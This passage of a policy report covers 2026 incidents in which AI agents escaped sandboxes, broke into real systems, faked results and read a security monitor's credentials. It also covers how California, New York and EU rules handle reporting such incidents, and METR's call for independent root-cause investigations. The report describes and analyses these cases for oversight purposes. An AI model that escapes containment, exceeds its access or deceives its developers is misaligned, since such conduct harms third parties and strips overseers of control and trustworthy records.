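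Both companies stopped the work after a model reached a real system, without waiting for a catch in the strict sense. They were still investigating the model's motives at the time. They treated the incidents mainly as containment failures. Most of the conditions for restarting concerned sandboxes, internet access and monitors, although OpenAI also required more evidence of alignment before its largest run. Starting with containment was sensible because a sealed sandbox is useful whatever the model's motives, but it doesn't change the model itself.

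### What the companies chose to disclose

In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with its six reports of such cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The public has details of only a small share of these incidents. Under a voluntary framework, a company decides which cases are concerning, how much to say about them and when.

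Anthropic has also begun to publish reports on its models' behaviour, separate from its regular risk reports and the documents that accompany each new model. It published its October report 11 days after discovering the false police tip. OpenAI's incidents on government websites happened during the summer, but the company did not disclose them until 25 September.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

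Three sets of rules require or will soon require developers to report some incidents to a government:

| | Events to report | Deadline | Status | Can it lead to withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Some deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not directly |
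| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not directly |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one resulting from someone gaining access to a model's weights and the other from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed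 to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The first three respond to a harmful event. The fourth is close to Redwood's idea of a catch, because a single act matters for what it reveals about the model. Weaker signs would trigger this duty only if they added up to proof of such deception.

To address gradually rising risk, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law protects employees responsible for addressing these risks if they report a serious danger.

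The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, was originally broader. The version legislators passed that June said an incident could include the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls, if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

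The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to comply. Under the code, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must also analyse the root cause and report any related patterns, including near misses. It may also have to update its assessment of the model's risks after near misses, so the code covers both single events and accumulating evidence.

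Signatories commit not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. They write most of the criteria for that judgement themselves. Under the Act, the European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an incident does not automatically lead to such an order.

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times.

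### How the rules apply to the 2026 cases

Most of the year's incidents would probably not be reportable in California. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, and they do not fit the clause on deception because the company found no attempt to conceal anything. The speedrun model got around a sandbox to enter a contest, which also falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. The agents faked some of their results, took control of OpenAI's systems and read the credentials of a security monitoring tool. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot about loss of control. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly inferred OpenAI was using. The law's exception for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability, not willingness to deceive a developer. Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report,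 because California exempts these reports from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

In Europe, an attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's duties mainly cover models that a company has put on the EU market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. Anthropic took about three months to notice the April break-ins and then about a week to report them publicly, so it would have met California's 15-day limit if the law had applied. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. Without a duty to monitor, a strict deadline may even discourage companies from looking.

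Another provision of SB 53 may matter more. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to pause after a certain kind of catch, as Redwood would like, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks that promise. A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

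Both state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so they would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to need fewer.

### Independent investigations of the root cause

Even the EU's code leaves it to the developer to explain why its model misbehaved. METR wants independent researchers to lead that work, or at least review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, published soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Companies would record every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its developer's or users' intentions, and the most serious incidents would get a full investigation.

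Investigators would first establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active, how its reasoning changed, whether it deceived anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

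METR and Redwood got much less access than this at OpenAI a few weeks later, so they were much better placed to describe the agents' behaviour than to find its root cause.

The case for an outside investigation is strongest when a developer wants to restart, because the company has commercial reasons to accept the first plausible explanation of what went wrong. If that explanation is mistaken, the company may meet all its own conditions without fixing the problem. Anthropic changed its mind about its models' motives within six weeks, and said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

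The main drawback is time. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. It also cannot investigate every incident. In May 2026 it reported 44 incidents in which agents at four companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A single team that spent two months on each would need more than seven years. Companies would also have to give outsiders access to valuable secrets, and some might search less thoroughly for incidents if every serious one brought in investigators.

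Investigators can do little with records that an agent has falsified. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should protect the tools that record the systems' actions as carefully as any other critical part of their security.
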